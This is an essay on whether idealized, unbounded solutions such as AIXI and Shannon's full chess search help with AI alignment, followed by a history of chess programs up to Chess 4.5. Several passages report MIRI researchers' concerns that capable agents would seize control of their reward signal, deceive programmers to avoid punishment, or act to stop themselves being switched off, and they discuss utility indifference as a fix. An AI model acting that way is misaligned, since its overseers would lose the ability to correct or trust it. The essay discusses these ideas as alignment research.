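Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so the shorter program gets 80% of the weight and the longer one 20%. The shorter program predicts that action A will earn 1 point and action B 0 points. The longer one predicts 0 points for A and 3 for B. A is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and B is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the agent chooses A.

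The calculation resembles minimax, but AIXI has no particular opponent, so it takes a weighted average over what the environment might do rather than taking the lowest value, as minimax would.

Unlike Shannon's full search, AIXI would never finish on any computer. It evaluates infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce an output. A programmer can make the procedure finite by limiting each program's length and running time. Soares's box needs only a version limited in this way.

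The box has to be indestructible because the program uses its hypotheses only to predict what score the box will give after each series of actions, and then carries out the series with the highest predicted score. If the program could damage the box, Soares thinks that series would very likely be one that opens the box and alters it to give the highest score every time. The score measures how good the answers are only as long as the box works as its makers intended.

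### A computer the size of Jupiter

As an example of a problem that we can't solve even in principle, Soares imagines a computer the size of Jupiter with access to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories. Its goal is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. He defines diamond as carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, and sets aside how the computer gets the carbon. He says that nobody knows how to program the computer to pursue this goal.

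Roughly, the program would have to build a model of the world from its observations, predict what would happen if it carried out various plans, and rank the results by how much diamond they contain. AIXI's way of modelling the world doesn't help with the ranking, because its hypotheses are programs that predict inputs, and it has no way to find the carbon atoms in them. A box that outputs scores removes this difficulty, because the program only has to predict a number.

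Soares finds it inadequate to have a supervisor press a reward button whenever the machine does something useful for making diamond, because the machine would then be maximizing button presses. Soares and Fallenstein expect very capable agents of this type to find clever ways to take control of their reward signal. They think punishing the agents for trying would only encourage them to deceive the programmers until they could succeed.

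Even a model that represents carbon atoms might not be enough. The machine could start with a theory in which atoms are the basic parts of matter, and later discover protons, neutrons and electrons. If its goal refers to atoms and its new model has no item called an atom, it needs some way to recognize diamond in the new model. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. People seem to manage something similar, since they know about rocks and other people first and can still recognize rocks after learning about atoms and smaller particles. Soares says nobody knows how to write a procedure for this, even one that would take impossibly long to run.

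Prediction is also a problem. In chess, the rules determine the position after each legal move, so a program can compare moves it will never play. The Jupiter computer, however, is part of the world it is predicting. If its program is deterministic, it will take exactly one action, so to compare its options it has to work out what would happen if it did something its program rules out.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a deterministic agent plays against an exact copy of itself. If it holds the copy's choice fixed while considering its own, defecting looks best. But the copy always makes the same choice, so either both cooperate or both defect. The rule "try each action and pick the best" is therefore incomplete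 until someone specifies what it means for an outcome to be what "would happen" if the agent took a given action.

The diamond example shows that a problem can remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power. It also shows that AIXI is a solution only under the assumptions that it is separate from its environment, exchanges inputs and outputs with it, and receives a reward that nobody can tamper with.

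### What the ideal program is for

Soares does not want anyone to run these ideal programs, and he notes that DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI. Their purpose is to help find concepts and methods useful for solving the problem, such as game trees and backtracking in chess.

Soares repeats the point in his 2016 comments, writing that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms". One MIRI paper described a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, but the method's running time might grow doubly exponentially. For an input of size 10, that could mean about 2^(2^10) steps, more than 10³⁰⁰. Soares still considered this progress, because the ideal methods it built on were uncomputable and could not handle such statements properly.

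Soares and Fallenstein argue that a theory can be useful even if it is too idealized to implement, because it "gives us the conceptual tools needed to design and evaluate safe heuristic approaches". Without such a theory, they say, people would have to judge a real system by intuition. Soares adds that if a heuristic approximates an ideal that would not work, "the approximation probably won't work too well either". He compares the tools MIRI hoped to find to probability theory. Nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner, but the theory helps people work out when a real program that handles uncertainty will succeed or fail.

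He therefore predicts that problems of this kind will be reliably useful to work on, however and whenever people build general AI. But he does not think all unbounded solutions give equally good guidance. In a footnote to *MIRI's Approach*, he says he suspects that a brute-force method for building models with several levels, from rocks down to particles, would be much easier to scale down than Solomonoff's method.

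Yudkowsky expects less of a theoretical solution to carry over to real systems. In his email, he predicts that the techniques people can use in a safe AI will have very simple cores, which take about three paragraphs to explain and look obvious afterwards, and that the complicated parts will not carry over. He regarded difficult proofs in MIRI's own work as a sign that its researchers were still confused. On this view, the useful part of Shannon's exact solution would be the idea of a tree with values passed back through it, which can be explained in a paragraph.

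### Whether theory comes first

Soares and Fallenstein claim only that "theory has often preceded application", and immediately add that "in many cases, application has preceded theory". Soares himself is more optimistic. He thinks people have a fairly good record of laying theoretical foundations decades in advance when they try hard enough, and cites Turing, Church and Kolmogorov as well as Shannon.

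The agenda depends more on a claim about what ought to happen. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out an earlier version in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, writing that "it is crucial that the theory come first" where mistakes can put lives at risk. In the later version, only "certain theoretical insights" have to come first. If theory always preceded practice, MIRI could have left the theory to ordinary AI research. It did the work because its researchers feared that the theory would come too late.

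Both versions of the agenda use an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) to show why testing is not enough. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the best, to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose signal rises and falls regularly. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using the capacitors that human designers rely on. The circuit would have failed in a room without computers. Soares points out that tests on a simulated board would have missed this if the programmers had not thought to simulate radio signals.

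The example supports his view that a search can succeed in ways nobody expected, and that a system can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. It is weaker support for putting theory first, because the radio was found in an experiment on real hardware, and a theory or simulation that left out radio signals would not have predicted it.

### Why work without limits on computing power

Even someone who wants theory first could study small programs that run. Yudkowsky prefers unbounded settings partly because practical details can hide the main idea. Deep Blue was far more complicated than Shannon's full search, and its code would have been a poor way to show Poe how a machine can play chess. Yudkowsky grants that building something might also have helped Poe. Gears that check whether a move is legal are easy to imagine, and adding gears to choose among legal moves might have led Poe to the idea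 of search. But building would have taken time, and Poe would have had to worry about the number of gears.

A full specification also settles what a proposal implies. When someone objects to a vague proposal for a safe AI, its author can reply that they meant something else. Hutter could not reply this way when critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, because he had specified AIXI completely. This is why Yudkowsky calls AIXI a turning point for alignment theory. The specification covers only AIXI, however, so showing that a practical system would behave the same way takes a further argument.

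Yudkowsky also suggests that more capable systems may be closer to the ideal. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones seem to human observers to just make good moves. If AI in general develops this way, an ideal agent may be a better guide to advanced systems than the quirks of existing ones.

Finally, some of the behavior that worried him was hard to reproduce in a small experiment. He wanted to study an agent that designs its own successor and tries to make sure the successor keeps the same goals. He considered this far beyond the AI programs of the time, so researchers studied it on paper for about nine years. Programs are more capable now, so this reason for working on paper is weaker than it was in the mid-2010s.

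He would not use the method for every problem. Robotic cars already run on real code, so he sees no point in a paper on steering one across an ideal flat surface with infinite computing power. The method suits problems that still confuse researchers at a basic level. People who think existing AI techniques need only a few adjustments to be safe will therefore see little reason to use it, even if they accept everything MIRI's writers say about chess.

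### From a vague worry to a working method

Yudkowsky's email describes progress on a single problem, the off switch. It begins with someone joking that they would like AIs to have an off switch but would not want to be the one holding it. The worry behind the joke is real, since an AI that expects someone to switch it off may try to stop them, but the joke does not define a problem that anyone could work on.

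Next, someone turns the worry into a definite question. For the off switch, the question is whether a person can change an agent's goals by pressing a button, without giving the agent a reason to press the button itself or to prevent the person from pressing it. MIRI's researchers called this utility indifference, because the agent should be indifferent to whether the change happens. After that, someone solves the problem in unbounded form. "Much later", in Yudkowsky's words, someone finds a version that works in practice with the machine learning techniques then in use.

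Chess went through similar stages, from Zermelo's definition to Shannon's full search to Deep Blue. But Yudkowsky proposes to go through the stages on purpose, whereas Zermelo was not working toward a chess machine.

Yudkowsky had no finished example from alignment. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the off-switch problem, had proposed a method for utility indifference, which Yudkowsky said "completely failed to work". Yudkowsky still considered it a large advance on the joke, because anyone who had seen it would know there was a problem to solve before building such a system. He wrote that progress in AI safety "mainly looks like progress in conceptual clarity", and that much of the benefit comes from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are open. He expected that usable methods might take a long time to arrive.

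## What an unbounded solution does and does not show

Yudkowsky values unbounded solutions for the clarity they bring. Logic and a few small examples show how much clarity to expect and how far the claims about necessity and understanding hold.

### Two meanings of "solve"

The necessity claim is trivially true in one sense, because any program that works on a small computer also works on a large one. For example, once Torres y Quevedo had rules that his endgame machine could follow, he also had rules that an unlimited computer could follow. But in this sense, the claim doesn't help researchers decide what to look for first.

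The claim also depends on "solve" meaning the same thing for both computers, and in the chess example it doesn't. Shannon's full search plays perfectly, while a practical program only has to play well. Someone can write a program that plays fairly well without knowing how to play perfectly. A very simple one could try each legal move, add up the values of the pieces left on each side, and pick the move with the best balance. Writing it requires no search tree and no thought about the opponent's replies. The program would capture whatever it could and lose to any careful opponent, but it would usually end up far ahead of a program that moves at random.

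A modest machine is also enough to refute Poe. The LessWrong user gjm argued this in a comment on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), writing that one could build a contraption like Babbage's that searches a couple of plies ahead, and that it would play badly but still beat some beginners. If so, the limited search in Shannon's paper refutes Poe without needing an unlimited computer.

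Logic alone can't settle the more substantial version of the claim, which is that programmers need an ideal program before they can write a strong practical one or be sure it is reliable.

### Programs that nobody wrote out

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one to recognize cats, programmers show it labelled pictures, score its answers, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights to improve the scores. They never write down what a cat looks like. The result is a program that recognizes cats, though the programmers could not have written out its steps beforehand for a computer of any size. In *MIRI’s Approach*, Soares describes researchers improving such networks without a theory of why they worked so well or a solid idea of what went on inside them.

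People can therefore obtain a solution without being able to state one. If "solve" in Arbital's strong version of the necessity claim means writing out the steps of the task, training is a counterexample.

Soares would probably reply that researchers already knew an unbounded, brute-force solution to such tasks. Given something that scores answers, like his indestructible box, they could try every program up to some length and favor those that score well. On this view, training is a way to find a good program with less computation.

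For picture recognition, this reply is right. Anyone who can train a network has examples and a score, which are enough to describe the brute-force search. But the reply replaces a program that recognizes cats with a program that looks for such programs. The same search would work for speech or handwriting with a different scorer, so being able to describe it shows only that a person knows how to score answers about cats.

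A good score on a fixed set of examples doesn't guarantee a good program either. A program that stores a thousand pictures and their labels gets a perfect score on those pictures but can't label a new one. Soares's search avoids this because the box keeps producing new pictures and the search gives more weight to simple programs. Trained networks often do well on new pictures too, but we can't tell why from their scores on the old ones.

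Language is a harder case for Soares, who imagines a box that scores answers about a conversation. Nobody has such a box. *Computation Chess and Language in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts chess, which is finite and has definite rules, with natural language, which has open-ended rules and diffuse objectives. Developers of language models use other scores instead. They first train a network to predict the next word in existing text, which already contains the right answer. Then they often train it further on people's ratings of its replies.

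The first score measures prediction and the second measures what the raters like. Neither defines a good conversation, yet the resulting programs converse well. Soares can say that developers knew how to maximize both scores by brute force, but that doesn't mean they could have stated a program for good conversation, even in principle. They obtained one anyway, at least by ordinary standards. Soares could answer that a substitute score is good enough for a chatbot but dangerous for a far more capable machine, which might raise the score in ways nobody wants. That is a reason to worry about the substitute, but it doesn't show that people must be able to state a solution before they can have one.

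### Nim and chess

Yudkowsky defends the claim about understanding most fully in Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, the original version of the LessWrong dialogue. Blaine, who admires Solomonoff's method of prediction, tells a computer scientist named Ashley that people who can write code to solve a problem on an unlimited computer "have become less confused". Ashley takes him to mean that they "crisply understand the question itself, in some sense". The two games in Shannon's paper show that someone can understand a question and still understand little about its answer.

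In Nim, the binary rule decides any position at once: the player to move is losing if every column has an even number of ones, and winning otherwise. Large piles are hardly more work than the earlier example of 3, 4 and 5. Here are piles of 30, 40 and 50:

| Pile | 32s | 16s | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
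| Number of ones | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Only the 4s column is odd, and only the pile of 30 has a one there. The winning move is to take four matches from that pile, leaving 26.

The proof that the rule works is short. A move changes one pile, so it changes at least one digit in that pile's row, and each changed digit switches its column between even and odd. If all the columns are even, any move makes at least one of them odd. If some column is odd, the player to move can make them all even by finding the leftmost odd column, choosing a pile with a one in it, and flipping that pile's digit in every odd column. The leftmost digit to change goes from one to zero, so the pile gets smaller and the move is legal. An empty table has zero ones in every column, which is even, so a player who always leaves even columns eventually takes the last match.

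An exhaustive search also plays Nim perfectly. For piles of 30, 40 and 50, it would have to classify up to 31 × 41 × 51 = 64,821 positions as won or lost. A programmer could write the search knowing only the rules of the game. The search doesn't use the binary rule or show why it works, though someone who studied its list of lost positions, such as 1–2–3, 1–4–5 and 2–4–6, might discover the rule.

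Full search is the only known method for perfect play in chess from the opening position. If it finds that White can force a win, the only explanation it provides is the tree itself, in which White has a good answer to every reply until checkmate. Chess players can sometimes give a better reason. Suppose White has a pawn on a5, Black has only a king, and White's king is too far away to matter. The pawn needs three moves to reach a8 and become a queen. On Black's turn, the king can catch the pawn if it can step into the square with corners at a5, a8, d8 and d5; otherwise the pawn will become a queen. This rule settles many endings without calculating moves, and it explains why the distance matters.

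Shannon doubted that chess would ever have a simple exact formula, because its rules are arbitrary and complicated. If he was right, many winning positions may have no explanation shorter than the game tree. A defender of the understanding claim could then say that the search leaves nothing out in those positions. But the win in the pawn ending does have a short explanation, and the search doesn't supply it.

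Shannon's position dictionary contains even less insight. A program that only looks up moves would need no rule for how a knight moves or what counts as checkmate, and it could play checkers with a different dictionary. It would repeat a chess master's mistakes if the master filled in the moves. If the full search filled them in, the program would play perfectly, even for an owner who knew nothing about chess.

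Yudkowsky could fairly reply that his claim is about people who can state a solution, not people who merely have one. Whoever wrote the search that filled the dictionary had to know the rules and how to carry results back through the game tree, so they would understand the question. They still wouldn't know what makes a position good, which Shannon needed to know for his evaluation function.

### Levin's universal search

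Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, found a single procedure that solves any problem whose answers a program can check, as long as an answer exists. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces it with two methods for searching a game tree. If it is unclear which one will be faster, run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as the faster method would have taken alone. Levin's universal search does the same with every possible program:

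1. Run all programs in parallel, giving a program that is ℓ bits long a share of 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time.
2. Whenever a program produces an output, check whether it solves the problem.
3. Stop at the first output that passes.

Suppose the problem is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Most programs will print nonsense or run forever. Eventually one will print 89 and 97, and the procedure will multiply them, get 8,633, and stop. The person who set this up needs to know how to multiply, but not how to find factors.

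The search takes at most about 2^ℓ times as long as the best program of length ℓ, counting the time to check its answer. If a 20-bit program could find the answer in one second, the search would need up to about a million seconds, or 12 days. If the shortest fast program were 1,000 bits (125 bytes) long, the factor would be about 10³⁰¹. Hutter notes that Jürgen Schmidhuber developed practical variants by choosing the programming language carefully and reusing parts of earlier solutions, among other tricks.

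Levin (2022) recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov was not impressed by the optimality of universal search, which he found too abstract. Kolmogorov was much more interested in Levin's remark that every search problem reduces to a single tiling problem. The reduction shows a connection between problems that look different, whereas universal search treats every problem the same way.

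The search applies to mathematics too, because a program can check a fully written-out proof line by line. In principle, the search would find a proof of any theorem that has one. A programmer could write it without knowing any of the mathematics in the proof, even though mathematicians might learn a great deal from that proof. Levin says it is hard to tell how mathematicians find their proofs. He suspects that people have some efficient, general method of guessing built in, since evolution did not prepare them to write mathematics, but he calls part of this "just a feeling".

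Levin also recalls a case where mathematicians had a practical algorithm but had still missed something important. The school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² multiplications of single digits, and mathematicians generally believed that no method could do much better. Kolmogorov challenged his seminar participants to prove this. Anatoly Karatsuba instead found a faster method, which Andrei Toom then improved.

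Karatsuba's method works even for two-digit numbers. To multiply 23 by 45, the school method uses four products: 2 × 4, 2 × 5, 3 × 4 and 3 × 5. Karatsuba's uses three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 5 = 15, and (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) = 45. The number of tens is 45 − 8 − 15 = 22, so the result is 800 + 220 + 15 = 1,035. For long numbers, applying the method repeatedly to their halves saves a lot of work. People had known a correct procedure for multiplication for centuries without finding this faster one.

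Solomonoff's method of prediction is another solution that requires little knowledge of how anyone does the task. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Ashley doubts that a formal rule could predict sequences as well as the mathematician Terence Tao, because nobody knows how Tao thinks. Blaine answers that the method runs all possible programs, including an exact copy of Tao. He presents this as a strength because it helps to prove that the method will do at least nearly as well as Tao in the long run. But it also means that people can state the ideal program without learning anything about how Tao thinks.

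The method leaves part of the question open because, as Blaine admits, its probabilities depend on the choice of universal machine, which is roughly the language the programs are written in. In the earlier AIXI example, programs of 10 and 12 bits had weights in a ratio of four to one. In a language where the second program took only 8 bits, the ratio would be one to four. The choice matters less as data accumulates, but it could decide the answer when there is little evidence.

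### A specified task and a way to check it

These cases suggest a narrower claim than Yudkowsky's. An unbounded solution by search shows that someone has specified a task exactly enough for a program to list the possibilities, and that a program can check how each one turns out, but it need not show anything else. The rules of chess make both possible by determining which moves are legal and whether a finished game is a win, a loss or a draw.

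A solution doesn't have to be quick to verify if computing power is unlimited. Levin's procedure would be of little use for finding the best opening move, because nobody can quickly verify that a move is the best one. But a program can recognize checkmate immediately, and minimax can work backward from the final results of all possible lines of play to evaluate the first move.

Some unbounded solutions avoid checking individual answers. The procedure in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) searches for proofs that a program always gives the specified result, and runs the program with the best proven time limit. It takes at most five times that program's proven limit, plus overheads that Hutter calls tremendous. It still needs a formal specification, and Hutter writes that his theorem "does not help at all" for poorly specified problems.

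But Poe also had the rules of chess, and he was still confused. He lacked the idea that a machine can work through possibilities, and the rules do not define the best move against an opponent who is trying to counter it. So the unbounded solution to chess did bring real understanding. But the idea of trying every possibility only has to be discovered once. After that, a new brute-force solution mostly shows that someone has specified one more task, and how much we learn from it depends on how hard the task was to specify.

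An unbounded solution may reveal little about how to build a practical one. John_Maxwell, another commenter on the LessWrong dialogue, pointed out that an unlimited computer could sort a list by trying every order until it found a sorted one. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so at one per microsecond the search could take 77,000 years. Nothing in this brute-force program points to the practical method of sorting each half of the list separately and then merging the halves, which takes fewer than 100 comparisons.

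A commenter called Optimization Process replied that the wasteful program is still a huge step up from not understanding "sorting" well enough to write any program. That is true for someone who doesn't know what a sorted list is. Most people who want to sort a list already know, so writing the wasteful program would clear up very little for them.

gjm proposed a finer scale. It starts with having no idea and goes on to a method that needs infinite computing power, then a finite but absurdly large amount, then a computer made from the whole universe, then a few orders of magnitude more than we have, and finally realistic resources. gjm suggested that each step may take a comparable advance in understanding. On this scale Solomonoff's method, which no finite computer can run, completes only the first step. Shannon's full search is finite and so starts further along, and the limited search in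 the same paper gets close to the end. The stages are rough, and nothing guarantees that the steps between them are equally hard, but the scale makes it easier to see how much work an unbounded solution can leave.

The negative side of the understanding claim, that people who can't state an unbounded solution are confused about the problem, is false for some clear questions. A commenter called Bunthut gave the example of finding the input that gives a function its largest value. If there are infinitely many inputs, a program can keep trying them without ever knowing whether a better one remains. Bunthut understood the question and doubted that any general method could exist.

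The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop, is an even clearer example. A beginner can understand it, yet Turing's work implies that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Researchers may therefore lack a solution because none exists, and proving this can be a sign of excellent understanding. One has to rule out this possibility before concluding that they are confused.

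### How a false solution can look complete

Yudkowsky knew that an unbounded solution can be worthless, and he described three ways this can happen. In the first, someone defines an ideal chess program as one that always plays the move with the greatest goodness, and writes goodness as a Greek letter to make the paper look formal. A programmer can write the code that reads the moves and draws the board, using random numbers in place of goodness, but doesn't know what to write for the part that calculates goodness.

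Yudkowsky recommends trying to write the program to catch this mistake, at least as pseudocode, an informal outline of its steps. The programmer in his story discovers the gap by trying and failing to write the missing part, before running any code, so a whiteboard may be enough. Until the outline is complete, he advises treating the symbol as a name for something one doesn't yet understand.

Asking for the steps is a good test because notation alone can hide differences in how a value is calculated. Shannon uses the same symbol, f(P), for the exact value of a position in any game. In Nim the binary rule calculates it directly, while in chess only the full search is known to calculate it for every position. But authors can also believe that a step is complete when it isn't. Zermelo's 1913 argument about the length of a winning line had a gap that went uncorrected until König found it in 1927.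 Yudkowsky admits that some errors are more likely to survive when nobody can run the code. Testing a small version sometimes helps. For example, a programmer could test the full search on tic-tac-toe before trusting the same code for chess. There may be no such small version of an agent that redesigns itself.

The second mistake is to assume away the confusing part of the problem. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that designs its own successor. The agent could simulate the successor exactly and approve it if the results are good. This is a complete solution for an unlimited computer, but it doesn't explain how an agent could trust a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail. It also requires the agent to be larger than its successor, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last.

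Yudkowsky treats it as a warning sign when such a paper is too easy to write. The remedy is to say exactly what the solution left out and make it a new requirement. In this case, the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. He then considered agents that try to prove things about their successors in formal logic, with no limit on how long they search for proofs. Nobody knew how to make this work either, which he took as evidence that the new version still contained something confusing. He acknowledged that the difficulty might come from the logic and disappear for agents that reason with probabilities.

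Ease by itself is a poor warning sign. A researcher who distrusted every easy paper would also distrust Shannon's full search, which took only a paragraph to describe, and the good safety techniques that Yudkowsky himself expects to have simple cores. When a proposal leaves something out, it is more useful to make the missing part a requirement, because other people can then check whether the next proposal meets it. Someone still has to notice the omission, which is hardest for the person who made it.

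In the third mistake, the confusing part stays in the formula as an extra term. AIXI's calculation makes no allowance for a machine that could drop an anvil on its own computer. To correct this, someone might write:

value of an action = AIXI's usual value + *R*

where *R* covers everything the action does to the machine itself. If there is no way to calculate *R*, there is no longer a program to run, and the problem is exactly as hard as before. As with goodness, the test is to ask how to calculate the term.

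This test should work whenever someone applies it, but an uncalculated term isn't always a mistake. Shannon's evaluation function ends with a plus sign and three dots, and he says that many other terms should be included. A program can still play without them, and people can learn from its games how much they matter. Mathematicians also drop terms when they can prove that the dropped terms add up to little. Neither justification applies to *R*, because the loss of the computer could outweigh everything else in the formula, and nobody can run AIXI to find out.

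All three tests detect missing pieces, so a complete program for the wrong task can pass them. Suppose a programmer copies Shannon's full search but swaps "highest" and "lowest" by mistake. The program has no undefined symbol or leftover term, and with unlimited computing power it would play optimally to lose. Anyone who knows the rules of chess would spot the mistake, because the rules define a win, but alignment has no agreed specification to compare the program with.

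## From minimax to Deep Blue, 1950 to 1997

Chess has an agreed specification, so it is a fair test of the guidance claim. That claim holds that the concepts in an unbounded solution carry over to practical algorithms. MIRI's writers also chose chess as their example. Some parts of the programs that led to Deep Blue come from Shannon's full search. Other parts came from chess players, chip designers and years of tournaments, and Shannon guessed wrong about which kind of program would win.

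### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning is a way of skipping branches that cannot change the minimax result. In the earlier example tree, White chooses between A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The replies to A are worth 1, 4 and 6, those to B are worth −7, 2 and 3, and those to C are worth −6, 0 and 5. A program with alpha-beta pruning goes through them in order:

1. It looks at all three replies to A and gives A the lowest value, 1. White can now be sure of at least 1.
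2. It looks at the first reply to B and finds −7. Black will choose that reply or a still lower one, so B is worth at most −7. White already has something better, so the program skips the other two replies.
3. It looks at the first reply to C and finds −6. C is worth at most −6, so the program skips the other two replies here as well.
4. It plays A, with a value of 1.

The program has evaluated five of the nine leaves. The four it skipped could have any values without changing the result. Chess players reason the same way when they see that one reply to a move wins their queen and don't check the other replies.

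The method is named after two numbers that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the value White can already be sure of, and beta is the value Black can already hold White to. In the small tree, the program needs only alpha. In a deeper tree, suppose Black has a reply that holds White to 5. If the program finds that White has an answer worth 6 to a different reply, it can stop examining that reply, because Black would prefer the first one. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, notes that early versions used only one of the two bounds and so examined some positions in deeper trees that they could have skipped.

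The savings also depend on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it starts with C, then tries B and then A, it looks at seven leaves. If it starts with B, then tries C and then A, it looks at all nine, because each move turns out better than the one before. The result is the same in every case, but the program saves the most work when it tries the best move first.

### How much pruning saves

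Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the best case in 1975. If every position has *b* legal moves and the search is *d* plies deep, full minimax looks at *b*^*d* leaves. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta looks at

*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the small tree, *b* is 3 and *d* is 2, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

The formula counts the leaves needed for two proofs. To prove that White can get at least 1, the program must check every Black reply to one good White move, which here means the three leaves after A. To prove that White can't get more than 1, it must check one good Black reply to every White move, which means the leaves worth 1, −7 and −6. The leaf worth 1 is in both groups, so the formula subtracts one. The first proof has the same form as Zermelo's definition of a forced win, which also requires an answer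 to every move the opponent might make.

With Shannon's figure of 30 legal moves per position, the numbers are:

| Depth in plies | Leaves in full minimax | Leaves in alpha-beta's best case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 59 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 |
| 6 | 729,000,000 | 53,999 |
| 8 | 656,100,000,000 | 1,619,999 |

Shannon expected a six-ply search to take more than 16 minutes per move, even at one position per microsecond. With alpha-beta pruning and perfect move ordering, the same machine would need about a twentieth of a second. Shannon's paper does not include alpha-beta, so his low opinion of full-width search rested on a much higher estimate of the time it would take.

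Pruning still doesn't make perfect chess practical. It roughly halves the exponent, so a tree of 10¹²⁰ leaves would shrink to about 10⁶⁰. Evaluating those at one leaf per microsecond would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

A program can't order its moves perfectly either, because it would have to know the best move before searching for it. But it can guess well, because captures are often good and a move that was best in a shallow search is often best in a deeper one. By the 1990s, the best programs searched trees at most about 50% larger than the minimum.

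### Where alpha-beta came from

Alpha-beta pruning is a strong example for the guidance claim because its purpose is to get the minimax result with less work. According to *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*, researchers have proved that it chooses the same move as full minimax, or one of equal value. Such a proof requires an exact definition of minimax.

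But the proof came after the method. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought of the idea in 1956, when IBM programmer Alex Bernstein presented plans for a chess program at a Dartmouth College summer workshop. McCarthy objected that the program would waste time on branches that could not matter, but Bernstein was not convinced. McCarthy later wrote a more elaborate version with an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for each position. He did not realize that the simple version always gave the same answer as full minimax. Daniel Edwards and Timothy Hart, also at MIT, pointed this out and credited the proof to a colleague.

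McCarthy found alpha-beta pruning by thinking about wasted work in a practical program, and comparison with minimax later showed that skipping this work did not change the result. This fits Soares and Fallenstein's weaker claim about necessity, that theory helps to justify confidence in a heuristic. It gives less support to the claim that theory produces the heuristic.

The theorem also applies only to the tree the program searches, for which alpha-beta returns the minimax value. If the leaves are estimates six plies down, alpha-beta returns the same value minimax would compute from those estimates, even if they are wrong. The proof does not require a search to the end of the game, and it does not show that the chosen move is good chess.

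### The first programs were mostly selective

A few early programmers searched every move to a small depth. Alan Turing worked out a program on paper that looked at every move and every reply, then followed captures until the position was quiet. In 1952 he calculated its moves by hand in a game against a colleague, and the program lost. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos ran a program that searched every move to a depth of four plies, but on a 36-square board with no bishops.

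Bernstein's program, which ran on an IBM 704 in 1957, played on a full board. It used a list of questions about the position, such as whether the king was in check and whether castling was possible, to choose seven moves to search. It did the same for each reply, to a depth of four plies, so it examined 7⁴ = 2,401 final positions instead of around 810,000. Babbage had also planned to use a list of questions, but his was meant to choose the move to play rather than the moves to search.

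Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon moved further from exhaustive search in 1958. They gave their program goals, such as keeping its pieces safe and controlling the center, and each goal had its own procedure for proposing moves. The program searched the consequences of a proposed move and could accept the first move that was good enough, without looking for the best. Newell and Simon wanted to learn about human problem solving, so they were more interested in a program that chose moves the way a person does than in one that examined everything.

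In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) credits their program with alpha-beta pruning. Marsland writes only that people have known since their 1958 paper that pruning was possible, and it is unclear whether the program used the full method. Alpha-beta pruning differs from selecting seven moves, which may discard the best one, because it never skips a branch that could change the result.

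The most successful selective program of the 1960s was Mac Hack Six, which Richard Greenblatt and two colleagues wrote at MIT. In tournaments it normally considered up to 15 moves at each of the first two plies, nine at the next two and seven at the fifth. This allows 15 × 15 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 127,575 lines, compared with about 24 million in a full-width search of the same depth. Mac Hack Six stored the values of positions it had searched, so it did not have to search them again when a different order of moves led to them. Marsland says the program was better than all previous chess programs and most casual players.

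Mac Hack's success led several other people to write programs or proposals. The statistician Jack Good published the most substantial proposal, a 29-point plan, in 1968. According to Marsland, nobody claimed to have built a program from it, partly because some points were naive and it was unclear how to carry out others. Good's plan contained far more about chess than Shannon's paragraph on the full search, but a programmer could not translate it directly into code.

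Some evidence already favored full-width search. In 1966 and 1967, a program that searched every move, from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, won a match against a selective program that McCarthy had brought from MIT to Stanford. But the match had only four games, too few to establish which approach was better.

### Chess 4.5 and the return to full-width search

David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University won the first three North American computer chess championships, from 1970 to 1972, with selective programs they wrote with Keith Gorlen. They then wrote a new program, Chess 4.0, which examined every legal move and won the 1973 championship. They described a later version, Chess 4.5, in a 1977 book chapter.

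Full-width search examines every move, so it removed the hardest part of a selective program, the rule for deciding which moves to ignore. Such a rule has to work nearly every time. A rule that keeps the best move in 99% of positions would still discard the best move at least once in about a third of 40-move games. Often the second-best move is nearly as good, but sometimes the discarded move is the only one that saves the game. Full-width search avoids this error, although it can still misjudge the moves it examines.

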